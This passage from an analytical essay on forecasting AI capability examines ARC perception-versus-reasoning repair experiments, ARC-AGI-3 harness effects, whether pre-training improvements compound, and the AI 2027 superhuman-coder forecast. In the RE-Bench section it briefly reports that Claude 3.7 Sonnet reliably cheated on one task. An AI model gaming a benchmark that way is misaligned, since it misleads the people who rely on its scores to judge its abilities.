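Some of the test material is also weak. The sample questions on long videos include some about *Star Wars* and *Avengers: Infinity War*, and a model could have learned the plots of these films from text. Hendrycks and colleagues advise examiners to rephrase questions or use similar new ones, and they define each ability by a type of task so that better tests can replace the samples. This flexibility means that two graders can give the same system different scores. If a system scores close to the 95% threshold, a disagreement over one or two points could decide the result.

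Reynolds also objects that the examiners test each ability only once. A model might solve 70% of a set of reasoning problems today and 30% of similar ones in a new session tomorrow. Reynolds proposes repeating the tests after delays and under changed conditions. A forecaster could treat this reliability as another bottleneck, but the current score gives no points for it outside the memory tests.

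*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accepts that the underlying psychological theory has strong support, but points out that the theory doesn't determine the weights or how to adapt human tests to machines. It also reads the definition strictly, as requiring a system to match a well-educated adult on the whole profile. By that standard, a system that scored 96% would not be AGI.

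In a podcast discussion of the paper, Hanna and Bender reject the project entirely, describing the attempt to define and measure intelligence as eugenic at its root. Better tests or different weights wouldn't answer this objection, because it applies to any use of the score.

### What has changed since October 2025

Progress on the named gaps has been uneven. The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores suggests that models have become much better at finding rules in visual puzzles, as Khoja and Hiscott expected. Models still struggle with perception in general, as GPT-6 Astra's score on the at-a-glance visual questions shows. In world modeling, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that some video generators are beginning to learn how the physical world works.

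Adaptation looks harder. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this ability to ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out how to act in an unfamiliar environment. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. But the single adaptation point in the definition is for a much simpler card-sorting test, so a model could earn the point and still do badly on ARC-AGI-3.

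Hallucinations didn't improve steadily either. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, GPT-5.5 led on several objective benchmarks but was more likely than its competitors to give wrong answers with confidence. This shows that a company can release a stronger model without fixing hallucinations. Ordinary engineering may still be able to fix them, since other companies' models did better. The hallucination test is worth four points, which is the most a system can lose and still pass.

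These results can't be converted into a new total, because most come from tests that the definition doesn't use for scoring. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd doubts that GPT-5.4 would reach 100% on every ability, even with better software around it. He also guesses that 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some important abilities are hard to test.

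In a later note on the article, Khoja said the latest models had increased his confidence in the forecast, but he left the probabilities at 50% and 80%. He also wrote "AGI Score >= 95" where the article had "above 95%". A system could then miss five points instead of four, so half of the memory component would be enough if it got full marks on everything else.

Traders on Manifold, a betting site that uses play money, were less optimistic. In October 2025, when the market *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* was new, they gave a 35% chance of a score above 95% by the end of 2028. By December, they gave 30% for that date and 60% for the end of 2031. These figures are weak evidence because the market had few traders. Its rules also require the definition's creators or a credible third party to announce the score within six months of a model's release, so any forecast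 must include the chance that someone does the grading.

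## Repairing one step at a time: perception and reasoning in ARC-style puzzles

Khoja and Hiscott attributed most of GPT-5's lost reasoning points to perception, because leading models did much better on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text. That comparison is a simple repair experiment, in which the researcher supplies one step of a task in corrected or improved form, leaves the other steps unchanged and measures how much the score rises.

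Counting errors doesn't measure this gain, because a task that gets past one fault can fail on the next. In the AppWorld case, a better harness removed 366 call errors, but only 216 of the affected tasks succeeded. The same problem affects the long-running dispute over whether AI models fail ARC puzzles because they misread the pictures or because they reason badly about them.

### The ARC benchmarks

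François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a small block in the corner indicates how far to rotate a green shape. Chollet wanted to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems rather than accumulated knowledge, so many researchers took low scores as evidence of weak reasoning.

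ARC-AGI-2 (2025) has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) replaces them with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

### Describing each picture before reasoning

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, suspected that the models' main problem was perception. They point out that people also struggle with an ARC puzzle if they see it as rows of numbers. They tested the idea on three sets of ARC-style puzzles:

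- Mini-ARC has the same format as ARC, with smaller grids and fewer colours.
- Bongard-LOGO shows two groups of drawings, one of which shares a concept that the other lacks. The model decides which group a new drawing belongs to.
- ACRE shows six scenes containing various objects and a board that may light up. The model predicts whether the board will light up for new sets of objects, or answers that the evidence doesn't settle it.

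In the one-stage version, a model receives all the images and gives an answer. In the two-stage version, a model first describes each image in words without seeing the others. A model then receives the images and descriptions together and gives an answer. The images are described separately because a model that could compare them might mention the features that the rule depends on, and the repair would then include part of the reasoning.

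| Puzzles | Model that describes | Model that answers | One-stage score | Two-stage score | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% | 12.1 |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% | 11.0 |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% | 12.5 |
| ACRE | GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 82.5% | 60.5 |

GPT-4o, the stronger model, scored 93% on ACRE by itself. Its descriptions therefore closed 60.5 of the 71 points between the two models, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the difference is mainly one of perception. But they don't report a score for the opposite repair, in which GPT-4o would reason from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, and a forecaster needs that fourth score to calculate the interaction between the two repairs. If the opposite repair gained 40 points, the two would largely be substitutes. If it gained nothing, better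 reasoning would help only after perception improved.

The gains of 11 to 12.5 points are different because the models wrote their own descriptions. Anyone could have gotten those points by changing the prompts, so a forecaster should treat them as nearly certain. Some of the gain might also come from extra computation, since the two-stage version makes a model write much more before it answers.

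### Where the removed errors went

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on samples of 50 or 100 tasks. They divided each task into four steps: perceiving the demonstrations, inferring the rule, perceiving the test image and applying the rule. They attributed each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. They estimated that perception caused about 80% of failures overall, and 103 of 120 (86%) in the one-stage samples.

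Attributing each failure to the earliest faulty step gives it one cause but hides later faults. If a model misreads the demonstrations, we can't tell whether it could have inferred the rule from a correct reading. *Position* (2026) reports an extreme case, a test on ten complex pictures in which models had to find a visual clue, connect it to the question and calculate an answer. In the smaller models, up to 90% of the failures were attributed to missing the clue and none to the calculation, because these models rarely got as far as calculating.

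The Mini-ARC sample shows what happens when a repair lets more tasks reach the later steps. GPT-4o did all the work in both versions.

| Result on 50 Mini-ARC tasks | One-stage | Two-stage | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misread the demonstrations | 38 | 22 | −16 |
| Inferred the wrong rule | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Misread the test image | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Misapplied the rule | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| Correct | 6 | 13 | +7 |

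On net, the descriptions removed 16 errors in reading the demonstrations, while correct answers rose by seven and errors in later steps rose by nine. Individual tasks may have moved in other directions. A forecaster who counted all 16 as gains would expect the score to rise by 32 points, but it rose by 14 on this sample.

The increase in reasoning errors doesn't mean that GPT-4o reasoned worse, because it also read more tasks correctly. In the one-stage version, it read the demonstrations correctly on 12 tasks and inferred the wrong rule on 4 of them (33%). In the two-stage version, it read them correctly on 28 tasks and inferred the wrong rule on 9 (32%). It solved about half of the correctly read tasks in both versions.

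Multiplying the number of misread tasks by that proportion gives a rough estimate of the gain. If GPT-4o had read every demonstration correctly and solved half of the 38 tasks it originally misread, it would have gained 19 tasks and scored 50%. Counting all 38 as gains would give 88%. Even 50% is probably too high, because the puzzles that GPT-4o misread may also have harder rules. The estimate is also uncertain because the proportion comes from only 12 tasks.

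The same data suggest a large positive interaction between perception and reasoning. At the observed rates, perfect perception of both the demonstrations and the test images would fix about 23 of the 44 failures. Perfect reasoning alone would fix at most the 5 attributed to reasoning. Both together would fix all 44, at least 16 more than the sum of the separate gains.

The share of removed perception errors that became correct answers varied between benchmarks. Counting both perception steps, it was 7 of 15 on Mini-ARC and 11 of 19 on Bongard-LOGO. On ACRE, GPT-4o's descriptions removed all 32 of LLaVA-1.5's perception errors, and 29 of them became correct answers, presumably because ACRE requires little reasoning once a model knows what is in the scenes. A forecaster therefore can't apply one benchmark's share to another.

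### Repairing perception and reasoning separately

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried both repairs on four models in *Perception or Reasoning?*, using 200 questions from each of 17 visual benchmarks. To repair perception, a stronger model described the image without seeing the question, and the tested model answered with the help of that description. To repair reasoning, the tested model described the image, and the stronger model answered from that description. Yang and colleagues then counted how many failures each repair fixed.

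On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, better perception fixed 41% of the failures of the small model Qwen3-VL-2B, and better reasoning fixed 64%. These add up to 105% because about 32% of the failures were in both groups. Either repair was enough for those, which makes the interaction negative. Counting them once, the two repairs covered about 73% of the failures. Some of the remaining 27% may have needed both.

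The larger bottleneck depended on the benchmark and the model. On MMMU, better reasoning fixed more failures than better perception for all four models. The reverse was true on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. On a third benchmark, MME, better reasoning fixed more failures for two models, but for Gemma-3-27B, better perception fixed 79% of failures and better reasoning fixed 51%.

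These percentages are better read as upper limits on the improvement than as estimates of it. Yang and colleagues counted a failure as rescued if any of several attempts succeeded, with up to four attempts for perception. On a question with four options, four independent random guesses would include the right answer 68% of the time. The percentages also leave out questions the model originally got right but might get wrong after the repair.

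When better perception would raise a score a lot, forecasters may also want to assign a lower probability to solving that bottleneck. Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, improved scores less on benchmarks where better perception could fix more of the failures.

### The ARC-AGI-3 error budget

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of up to 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the levels of a game come in a fixed order. The score for a cleared level is

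(human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person therefore gets a quarter of the credit. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. The game score is the weighted average of the level scores, and it can't exceed the share of the total weight that belongs to cleared levels.

Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, built an agent around an open model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In one run on the 25 public games, it cleared 143 of 183 levels and scored 59.4%. Banwait divided the missing 40.6 points as follows:

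| Where the agent lost points | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Levels it never reached | 20.1 |
| Levels it reached but didn't clear | 9.2 |
| Extra actions on levels it cleared | 11.3 |

Clearing a stalled level is worth more than that level's own points, because it opens the later ones. Suppose a game has seven levels, with a total weight of 28, and an agent gets stuck on level 4. That level is worth 4/28 of the game, or 14 points, if the agent matches human efficiency. Levels 5 to 7 are worth another 64. If the agent has a 50% chance of clearing each later level it reaches, it gains on average

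(5 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.25 + 7 × 0.125) / 28 = 17 points

from them. Clearing level 4 therefore gains about 32 points in total, more than twice its own value.

Clearing every stalled level at full credit would have added 9.2 points to the score for the whole run if the agent had immediately got stuck again, and 29.3 points if it had gone on to finish every game.

### Did perception cause the losses?

Banwait attributes those 29.3 points, or 72% of the loss, to perception, meaning false beliefs about what the objects on the screen are and do. The budget can't establish this, since it would look the same if the agent had stalled because it explored badly or forgot what it had tried.

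The evidence about causes comes from the agent's logs, which show that it restated its goal a median of eight times on stalled levels, compared with once on cleared levels. In one game, it declared a level unsolvable after 739 actions and then made 1,240 more. The agent clearly didn't understand these games, but it may still have perceived them correctly, since a player can see every object and not work out the goal.

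Banwait also tested perception more directly, with a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the first level of one game. When the model received the board as numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and failed. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture, 12 when a description of the layout was added, and 6 when it could also write code. People need about 10. The differences are large, but Banwait ran only one trial of each version, on one level.

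On a harder level of the same game, Gemini failed with screenshots alone but finished in six actions after a briefing on the objects' roles and the game's mechanics. People have to discover those mechanics by playing, so the briefing repaired exploration and rule-finding as well as perception. Wang and colleagues avoided this kind of leak by describing each image separately.

Banwait's agent has a program that lists the objects on the board, calculates how they are related and guesses their roles, but this program was switched off in the run that produced the error budget. A later run with the program on scored 63.5%, 4.1 points more, although it cleared five fewer levels. That run also had new safeguards, a review step for when the agent was stuck, and less time. Banwait calls the comparison only suggestive. In the official competition, which uses hidden games, the agent's best score rose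 from 10.98% to 16.53% when the program was added, but that version also changed the agent's memory. Neither comparison supports using 29.3 points as the gain from better perception.

### Memory and exploration as alternative explanations

Better memory has produced much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a repair that left the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, unchanged. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, according to IT之家's news report *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the old history instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

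ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a newer model with and without a similar repair, at several levels of reasoning effort. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
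| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Starting from medium effort in the standard harness, each change alone raises the score: maximum effort by 24.1 points, and keeping the reasoning by 59.8. Adding both gains to the original score would give 122.5%. Together the changes gain only 60.0 points, so the interaction is −23.9. It had to be negative because scores can't exceed 100%. A model that keeps its reasoning scores 98.4% at medium effort, so extra effort can add at most 1.6 points.

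Other successful systems changed several things at once. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The method covers both identifying objects and discovering how they behave, so we can't tell from the score which had been the main obstacle. Zeng and colleagues also reran games that scored below 80, using more reasoning effort, and kept the better result.

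*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that scored 75.56% in the ARC-AGI-3 competition. Frieder started from the same open model as Banwait, with the same type of graphics processor and nine-hour limit. The agents test ideas about the rules in short batches of actions and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices, including further training and faster inference.

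These results weaken the case for perception as the main limit on ARC-AGI-3 but don't rule it out. A model that keeps its reasoning only has to work out what an object is once, so better memory can make up for slow or unreliable perception. The labels also overlap. *Position* attributes about 76% of failures to missing the relevant clue, which might sound like a perception problem, but its explanation is that the models don't start to search.

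### What to enter as the gain

A forecaster can use the net change in score when one step improves and everything else stays the same, which is 12 points for GPT-4o on Mini-ARC. The definition of "solved" should match the repair. On ACRE, giving LLaVA-1.5 descriptions as good as GPT-4o's adds 60.5 points, and perfect perception might add more. If a repair also reveals rules or goals, its gain is an upper limit on the gain from the step it was meant to test.

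The forecaster should measure the gains and any interactions again when a new model appears. GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 were already old when Wang and colleagues published their results, and ARC scores have changed a great deal since. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

A repair experiment usually provides little evidence about the solve probability. If the repair is already available, the main uncertainty is whether the benchmark's rules allow it. The Decoder quotes Chollet as accepting general-purpose settings that are available to all users, provided that companies report the settings and the cost. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning kept and 70.3% in the standard harness. A forecast that doesn't specify the harness could therefore be about 30 points off even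 if it is right about the model.

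## Do training improvements add up? Tests on language-model pre-training

Repair experiments change how an existing model handles a task. Developers run similar experiments on training methods for new models, and some have compared the gain from each change alone with the gain from all of them together. Most of this evidence concerns pre-training, when a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text.

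### Gains that multiply

Researchers often measure a training improvement by how much computation it saves:

compute efficiency gain = computation the old method needs / computation the new method needs for the same result

Efficiency gains multiply. If one change halves the computation needed and another cuts what remains to a third, the total gain is 6x. Because log 2 + log 3 = log 6, a forecaster can add the gains on a logarithmic scale, provided the changes don't interact.

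To convert these gains to benchmark points, suppose each doubling of computation raises a score by 2 points, much as Steinhardt assumed that every doubling of a model's size was worth the same. A 2x gain then adds 2 points, a 3x gain adds 3.2, and the two together add 5.2. A doubling usually adds less near the top or bottom of a benchmark's score range.

### Removing one improvement at a time

Ho and colleagues (2024) used a statistical analysis to estimate that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations were responsible. They mainly used ablations, which test a component's effect by removing or replacing it. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and swapped its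 components for alternatives, mostly older ones. They then compared how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| Component | What it does | Newer version | Older version | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation function | Transforms the signals inside the network | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17x |
| Position encoding | Keeps track of word order | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44x |
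| Normalization | Keeps internal values in a stable range | Before each block | After each block | 1.87x |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets the size of training steps over time | Cosine | Other common schedules | under 1.05x |
| Optimizer | Decides how to adjust the parameters | AdamW | SGD | 1.67x |

To test for interactions, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with older versions of everything in the table except the optimizer. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times more efficient. The measured gain was 1.33x, or 23% of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale.

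The shortfall may be much smaller than that. The 1.33x comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while the separate gains come from individual training runs at one size. Gundlach and colleagues report in a footnote that individual runs give a joint gain of 2.7x, which is 78% of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale. This seems the fairer comparison, since both the joint and separate gains then come from individual runs.

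They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced. The measured gain was 7.9x, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7x. This comparison adds little evidence, because it includes the same four changes. Without them, the predicted and measured gains from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer are both about 6x (21.7 / 3.55 and 7.9 / 1.33).

Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would do worse than in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. If training changes work the same way, they are complements, and it matters whether a test adds a change to the old system or removes it from the finished one. In the earlier benchmark with charts and long documents, removing only the chart repair from the finished system lowers the score by 50 points, and removing only the document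 repair lowers it by 40. These losses total 90 points, although the two repairs together gained only 60. For complements, then, the losses from removing each change add up to more than the combined gain, while the stand-alone gains add up to less. A forecaster who enters an ablation result as a stand-alone gain will therefore overestimate that gain.

### Adding improvements separately and together

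In *IMU-1*, Grigorev (2026) ran the test in the other direction, adding four changes to a 70-million-parameter model. Added separately, the changes lowered the loss by 0.020, 0.013, 0.012 and 0.002, a total of 0.047. Added together, they lowered it by 0.053. Grigorev takes this as a sign that the changes reinforce one another, which would fit the car analogy.

The difference of 0.006 could easily be chance, though. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in estimated computation. At that rate, 0.006 corresponds to a change of about 4% in estimated computation. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection counts a change in efficiency as significant only if it exceeds 5%, because random variation between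 training runs can produce smaller changes.

Whether two improvements combine well can also depend on the model. *OmniOpt* (2026) tested two refinements to an optimizer called Muon. On standard Transformers, using both was better than using either alone. On Gated DeltaNet, a design with a different attention mechanism, one refinement lowered perplexity (another measure of prediction error) from 24.26 to 24.02, and the other lowered it to 24.12. Using both gave 24.12, which was worse than using the stronger refinement alone.

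Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested much larger bundles of changes. They took a model recipe and a text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data gave a 12.0x gain and better recipes gave 3.7x. If these gains multiplied, the joint gain would be 44x. The measured joint gain was about 15x over six years (1.57x a year), only slightly more than the gain from data alone.

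Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because a formula that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the data explained 88% of the variance in scores across the 49 combinations. But such a formula can fit most combinations well and still be wrong when the recipe and the data are both new, which is the case a forecaster usually wants to predict. Noise may also explain part of the gap, since Patel and Han trained each combination only once.

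### One improvement at different scales

A gain measured on a small model may be different on a large one even if nothing else about the method changes. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, then fitted a curve to each:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as computation increases. Each time the LSTM's computation rises tenfold, the Transformer's efficiency gain grows by a factor of

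10^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = 1.9.

If each doubling of computation is again worth 2 points, the same improvement has these values:

| Where the two are compared | Efficiency gain | Value in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9x | 6.0 |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29x | 9.7 |
| Typical computation in 2017 | 77x | 12.5 |

A forecaster who relied on the smallest comparison would have entered less than half the points that the Transformer was worth at 2017 scale.

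Only the 7.9x figure is clearly within the range of the experiments. According to the fitted curve, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 operations to reach a loss of 4.4, but the largest LSTM in the study probably used around 10^17. The 77x figure is an extrapolation, though Ho and colleagues estimated a similar 60x for the same transition.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a computing budget between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase on model size. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla research found that size and text should grow at about the same rate. Steinhardt allowed 4 points for a better-trained base model because of this correction. Gundlach and colleagues calculated rather than measured how much efficiency a developer would lose by following the older advice, assuming that the Chinchilla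 formula was right. Their equation puts the gain from switching at about 1.2x at 10^20 operations, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22 (their figure for 2023) and 18x at 10^24. They acknowledge that it's unclear which advice many developers had been following.

### What accounts for the total gain

Gundlach and colleagues then combined everything to estimate the total gain over an LSTM at 2023 levels of computation.

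| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of the total | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x | 2.55 | 72% | Small experiments, extrapolated |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x | 0.57 | 16% | Calculated from a published formula |
| Changes treated as independent of scale | 2.6x | 0.41 | 12% | Small experiments and other studies |
| Total | 3,360x | 3.53 | 100% | |

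The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on the logarithmic scale. The innovations that Gundlach and colleagues treat as independent of scale gave less than 10x overall. Their 2.6x figure combines the measured 1.33x with other studies' estimate of 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word.

The total is very uncertain. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction changes the total to 485x or 35,860x, even if the curve still passes through the measured loss at 10^16 operations. The conference version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930x, about twice the current figure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers the argument about scale plausible but objects that the experiments use such small models that the result requires "heroically extrapolating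 out five orders of magnitude". It also notes that the study didn't test better data or post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Reflection found little useful signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters, which supports the objection about size, since the largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million.

The division into scale-dependent and scale-independent changes is also doubtful. Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference between the exponents for the modern and Retro Transformers, 0.093 and 0.089, as negligible. But if the curves continued to 2023 levels of computation, the gain of 1.33x would roughly double.

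Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the study understates the importance of scale, because the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with computation. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts that this advantage can exceed 7x at 10^22 operations with a well-chosen design. Using 7x instead of 2x would raise the total to about 12,000x and the scale-dependent share to 97%. The 7x figure is also an extrapolation, though the formula behind it correctly predicted results for some designs more efficient than those used to fit it.

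### Gains that may shrink

Some improvements seem to lose value in larger models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares AdamW, the standard optimizer, with ten alternatives. The best alternatives sped up training by up to 1.4x over AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but by only 1.1x at 1.2 billion.

Qiu and colleagues dispute this pattern. They found that three of the newer optimizers kept a gain of about 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as long as the learning rate and another setting were scaled correctly with model size. With incorrect scaling, the gain quickly disappeared. A poorly tuned baseline can instead exaggerate a gain. Wen and colleagues doubled AdamW's efficiency on a small model just by correcting the learning rate in a widely used recipe, and they attribute many reported gains of 2x to weak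 baselines. A forecaster should check how well the researchers tuned both the old method and the new one before assuming that the gain will carry over.

Better data may also matter less as models grow. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit from careful filtering because they have little capacity to spare, while a large model might learn more from a larger dataset of lower quality. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as computation increases, until it's best not to filter at all. If that is right, the estimated 12.0x gain from data could be too high for the largest models.

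### Rival estimates of yearly progress

Gundlach and colleagues' total corresponds to a gain of about 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues estimated 3x, and Patel and Han measured 1.57x on their small models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 4x and 5x from two families of models, but it had too little data to test whether gains vary with scale, so it assumes they are the same at every scale. Epoch AI's essay covers all stages of training and gives a best guess of 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

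*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to computation, which grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while shared improvements in method contributed a factor of 7.5. Methods also differed between companies, so that some needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability. This matters when a record passes from one company to another, as it did on MATH.

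These yearly rates depend on the system used for comparison, so they can't be used directly in a list of bottlenecks. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with more computation each year. The models' efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2x when measured against an ordinary Transformer. If the current record holder is a mixture-of-experts model, its score already includes that gain, so adding it to the forecast would count it twice.

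### Choosing the gain for a future system

The gain column should contain an estimate for the system that will exist on the forecast date, with its likely size, data and other methods. Suppose a new design is worth as much as 8 times more computation at today's budget and 16 times more if the budget is ten times larger. With 2 points per doubling, the design alone adds 6 points and the larger budget alone adds 6.6. Together they add 6.6 + 8 = 14.6 points, so the interaction is 2 points. If the design has a solve probability of 0.6 and the budget has a 0.5 chance of growing tenfold, independently, the expected gain is

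0.6 × 6 + 0.5 × 6.6 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.5 points.

Using the 16x figure for the design in every case would give 8.1 points, because it would credit the design with the larger budget even when the budget doesn't grow.

A method can also show almost no gain in a small experiment and still be necessary in a large one. Patel and Han argue that many model changes helped mainly by keeping large training runs stable, which let developers use more computation. A forecaster who gave such a change zero points might be too confident that a larger budget would raise the score without it.

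The best evidence comes from testing a change at several sizes. Before training its final model, which has 23 billion active parameters, Reflection tests changes on models with about 300 million to 6 billion and accepts only those that reliably improve efficiency across these sizes. It also periodically trains the next-largest model with many proposed changes combined, to find interactions early. The final model matched its predicted loss. Outside forecasters rarely have access to such tests, so they should widen the range of possible gains when the only evidence comes from small models. They should also check the effect on the benchmark itself, since a lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher score. At Patel and Han's largest budget, the GPT-NeoX recipe predicted text better than GPT-2's but scored worse on the benchmarks, possibly because of noise.

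## Adding up delays: the AI 2027 "benchmarks and gaps" forecast

In the forecasts so far, solving a bottleneck added points to a score. A forecaster can also give each bottleneck a delay in months and add up the delays to get a date. Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch did this in April 2025 for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. They predicted when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". The company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of this system as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

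Lifland and Jurkovic's "benchmarks and gaps" model starts with the date when AI systems saturate a benchmark called RE-Bench, then adds the months needed to cross seven gaps between that benchmark and a superhuman coder. They also built a simpler model that extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Lifland gave it less weight because it doesn't represent the gaps separately.

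### The starting point: RE-Bench

RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning research tasks from METR, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. On each task, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI score in early 2025 was about 0.6. The forecast leaves out two tasks, one that a model can pass by luck and one on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated.

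Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, which they thought was about the level of the best human. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. They set the curve's ceiling at 2.0 on average, although the ceilings estimated in the original RE-Bench paper average only 1.67 over the seven tasks. They report that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moves the date by about half a year.

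Their final forecasts allowed for more uncertainty than the curve. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% range from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic gave one from August 2025 to November 2026.

Epoch AI reports a score of 1.13 at the end of 2025, close to the median forecast of 1.1 in the AI Digest's survey. Gemini 3 Pro achieved that score on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI notes that newer models might have done better. The record had risen by 0.52 in a year. At the same pace, it would have reached 1.5 around September 2026, within Jurkovic's range and a few months before Lifland's median.

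Later results use a different scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists pass rates of 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6, taken from METR's logs. METR's pass mark is the average score of its human testers, so a model could pass nearly every run and still average less than 1.5.

### The seven gaps

The table gives the forecasters' estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

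| Gap | What the next milestone adds | Lifland: median | Lifland: 80% range | Jurkovic: median | FutureSearch: median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizon | Month-long coding projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 2–144 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Files totalling more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 0.5–18 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | No tests, and only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 0.8–45 | 3 | 18.3 |
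| Parallel projects | Several projects that affect one another | 1.4 | 0.5–4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.5–6 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many copies as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 1–48 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 | 1–30 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | | 32.6 | 74.6 |

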